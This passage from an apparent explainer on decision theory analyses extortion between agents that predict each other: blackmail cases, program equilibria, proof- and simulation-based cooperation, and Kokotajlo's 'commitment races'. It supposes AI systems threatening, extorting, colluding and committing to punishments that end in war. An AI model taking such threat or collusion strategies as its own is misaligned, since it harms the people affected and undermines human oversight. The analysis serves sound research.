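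The predictions need not be very accurate for threatening to be worthwhile. Suppose the target identifies either of the threatener's two possible rules correctly with probability *c*, and pays whenever it expects harm after a refusal. An updateless threatener who uses conditioning then expects 3*c* − (1 − *c*) = 4*c* − 1 from threatening. It expects 3(1 − *c*) from never harming, because the target sometimes pays by mistake. Threatening is better if *c* is above 4/7, or about 57%.

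The target's reasons change if it learns of the threat before choosing. In Soares and Fallenstein's counterfactual blackmail case, a researcher who can perfectly predict an artificial agent may release a virus that would cost each of them at least $150 million. Only a $100 million payment from the agent will stop the virus, and the researcher releases it only if confident that the agent will pay. Once the agent has seen the virus, paying costs less than refusing under every decision formula that updates on that observation. An agent that chooses its whole rule in advance refuses to pay, so the researcher never releases the virus.

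In their "retro blackmail" variant, the researcher makes the prediction from the agent's original source code, which the agent has since had a chance to rewrite. An updateless CDT agent now pays as well, because nothing it does today can physically alter the old code. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that an agent who reasons causally might give up $49 million to avoid a modification that would make it refuse. An FDT agent refuses, because it treats the old code's behaviour as depending on the same choice.

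Conditioning can also give a target a bad reason to pay. In another of their cases, an agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether the scandal will happen and asks for $100 million only if exactly one of two things is true: the scandal is coming, or the agent will pay on receiving the request. An agent who has received the request and conditions on paying concludes that there is no scandal, so it pays, even though paying has no effect on the scandal. The researcher makes no threat and only exploits the agent's habit of treating its own choice as evidence about the scandal. An agent who follows this rule loses $100.2 million on average, while one who refuses loses $0.6 million. Updateless EDT avoids the mistake by comparing these averages.

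### Whose rule comes first?

The threatener's column of the table assumes that the target predicts the threatener's rule and adapts to it, and the target's column assumes the reverse. If two FDT agents each followed their own column, the threatener would adopt "harm only if refused", the target would refuse, and the payoffs would be (−1, −5). Each would have predicted the other wrongly, so the two assumptions cannot both hold.

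A graph that includes both predictions has an arrow from Ã to B̃ and another from B̃ to Ã. Hammond and colleagues compare the rational outcomes of such a graph to the solutions of a cyclic causal model, of which there may be many or none. If both agents play best responses, all three pure equilibria of the demand game are solutions. The target pays in one and refuses in the other two. The graph gives no reason to treat either agent's rule as the starting point.

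MacDermott and colleagues mention that the twins' policies could be drawn as causing each other, but choose to model the world from one agent's viewpoint. The graph then needs only the arrow from that agent's rule to the other's, so it has no cycle. For the twins, the choice of viewpoint makes no difference, because cooperation is the recommended action from either one. In the demand game, the choice determines the result, which is (3, −3) from the threatener's viewpoint and (0, 0) from the target's.

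The better predictor can still be at a disadvantage, because an agent who always adapts to its prediction in effect lets the other agent go first. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game, due to Vladimir Slepnev, in which a human and a program each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. The program can simulate the human perfectly. A human who knows this writes 9, and the program predicts this and writes 1. Similarly, a threatener who perfectly predicts a stubborn target gets 0, and a target who perfectly predicts a stubborn threatener loses 3.

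### Programs that read each other's code

Moshe Tennenholtz's program equilibrium (2004) formalises mutual prediction. Players submit programs instead of actions. Each program reads the other's source code and outputs an action, and a pair of programs is an equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different one. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes Tennenholtz's solution to the prisoner's dilemma, a program that cooperates if its opponent is an exact copy and defects otherwise. Two copies of this program cooperate, and if one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects.

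The causal graph for this setting has no cycle. The players choose their source codes separately, and each action then depends on both codes, so the codes are object-level variables with arrows to the actions. But more outcomes become possible in equilibrium. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates Tennenholtz's main theorem, which says that an equilibrium can produce any payoffs the players could reach by choosing their strategies independently, as long as each player gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself against an opponent trying to minimise its payoff.

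In the demand game, a target facing a threatener who always harms can guarantee itself a payoff of −5 by refusing, and a threatener facing a target who always refuses can guarantee itself 0. The theorem therefore allows (0, 0) and (3, −3). It also allows an equilibrium in which the target pays and is still harmed 40% of the time, with payoffs of (2.6, −5). The target cannot gain by switching programs, because the threatener's program would harm any target that submitted a different one. Reading each other's code therefore lets the agents settle on more outcomes, including some that are worse for the target than ordinary extortion.

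Programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves are fragile, because two versions that differ by a single character defect against each other. One alternative is a program that cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, discuss a version that searches for proofs up to a fixed length. Two copies of this program cooperate if the length limit is high enough, even though their conditions for cooperating seem circular.

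*Math for AI safety* (2026) traces this surprising result to Löb's theorem. Roughly, the theorem is that if a proof system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both programs cooperate". If it were provable, each program would find the proof and cooperate, making the statement true. The system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both programs cooperate, and each program finds that proof and cooperates.

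Proofs about a large neural network may be infeasible, so Cooper and colleagues study programs that run each other. In an earlier design by Oesterheld, a program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its action. Two such programs simulate each other until one cooperates unconditionally, and then each program up the chain copies that cooperation. With ε at 5%, this takes 19 simulations on average. The unconditional action gives the chain a starting point, which a cyclic graph lacks. If that action were defection, the same procedure would always produce defection.

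In the demand game, the two sides would want different defaults. Suppose the threatener's default is "harm only if refused", the target's is "refuse", and each otherwise simulates the other and adapts. The threatener keeps its threat if it finds that the target gives in, and drops it if the target refuses. The real threatener and the real target run separate chains of simulations, and when ε is small, each chain is about equally likely to end at either default. In about a quarter of cases, the threatener's chain ends with the threat and the target's with the refusal, so the threatener carries out the harm. Cooper and colleagues let programs share a source of random numbers, which could prevent this clash by making both chains end at the same default. The designers would still have to agree on which default should prevail.

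Duclaux and colleagues also study programs with only partial, probabilistic information about each other. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency increased both the cooperation that equilibria could sustain and the cooperation that emerged when successful programs spread through a population. In the demand game, a payment only moves money from one agent to the other, so there is no such shared gain. Transparency in that game makes both threats and refusals easier to rely on.

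### Races to commit first

Each program's designer has to decide whether the program should adapt to the other one. A stubborn threatener adopts the rule "harm only if refused" whatever the target's rule is, and a stubborn target always refuses. An adaptive agent predicts the other's rule and responds as well as it can.

| | Target is stubborn | Target is adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener is stubborn | (−1, −5) | (3, −3) |
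| Threatener is adaptive | (0, 0) | (0, 0) or (3, −3) |

As with visible commitments, stubbornness helps an agent only if the other side adapts. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) worries that this will push agents who judge acts only by their consequences to commit as early as possible. He calls them "bullies", because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and "cowards", because they give in to credible threats.

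In Kokotajlo's account, "first" refers to the order in which an agent's own thinking leads it to learn about other agents, not to clock time. When an agent chooses, it gives way to the commitments it has already learned about, so it can lose the race by thinking about its opponent too soon. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making a whole set of commitments at once, so it does not take an agent out of the race. The agent still has to decide how long to think before becoming updateless, and while it thinks, others may be predicting it and making their own commitments.

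The danger is that agents commit before they understand the situation. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullying. One counts any demand above a certain standard of fair division as bullying, and the other uses a slightly different standard. Years later they meet, each makes a demand that it considers fair, and their commitments force them into war. He argues that agents intelligent enough to foresee this could still commit too early, because they would gain together from learning more first, but each gains by committing sooner. He presents these as strong claims, weakly held. His argument is informal and does not establish how often agents would be able to predict each other well enough for a race to commit to begin.

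One suggested remedy is a compulsory delay, during which agents can withdraw their commitments after seeing what the others have done. Agents with no contact could not observe one another's provisional commitments, so they would have to predict both those commitments and whether the other side would respect the delay.
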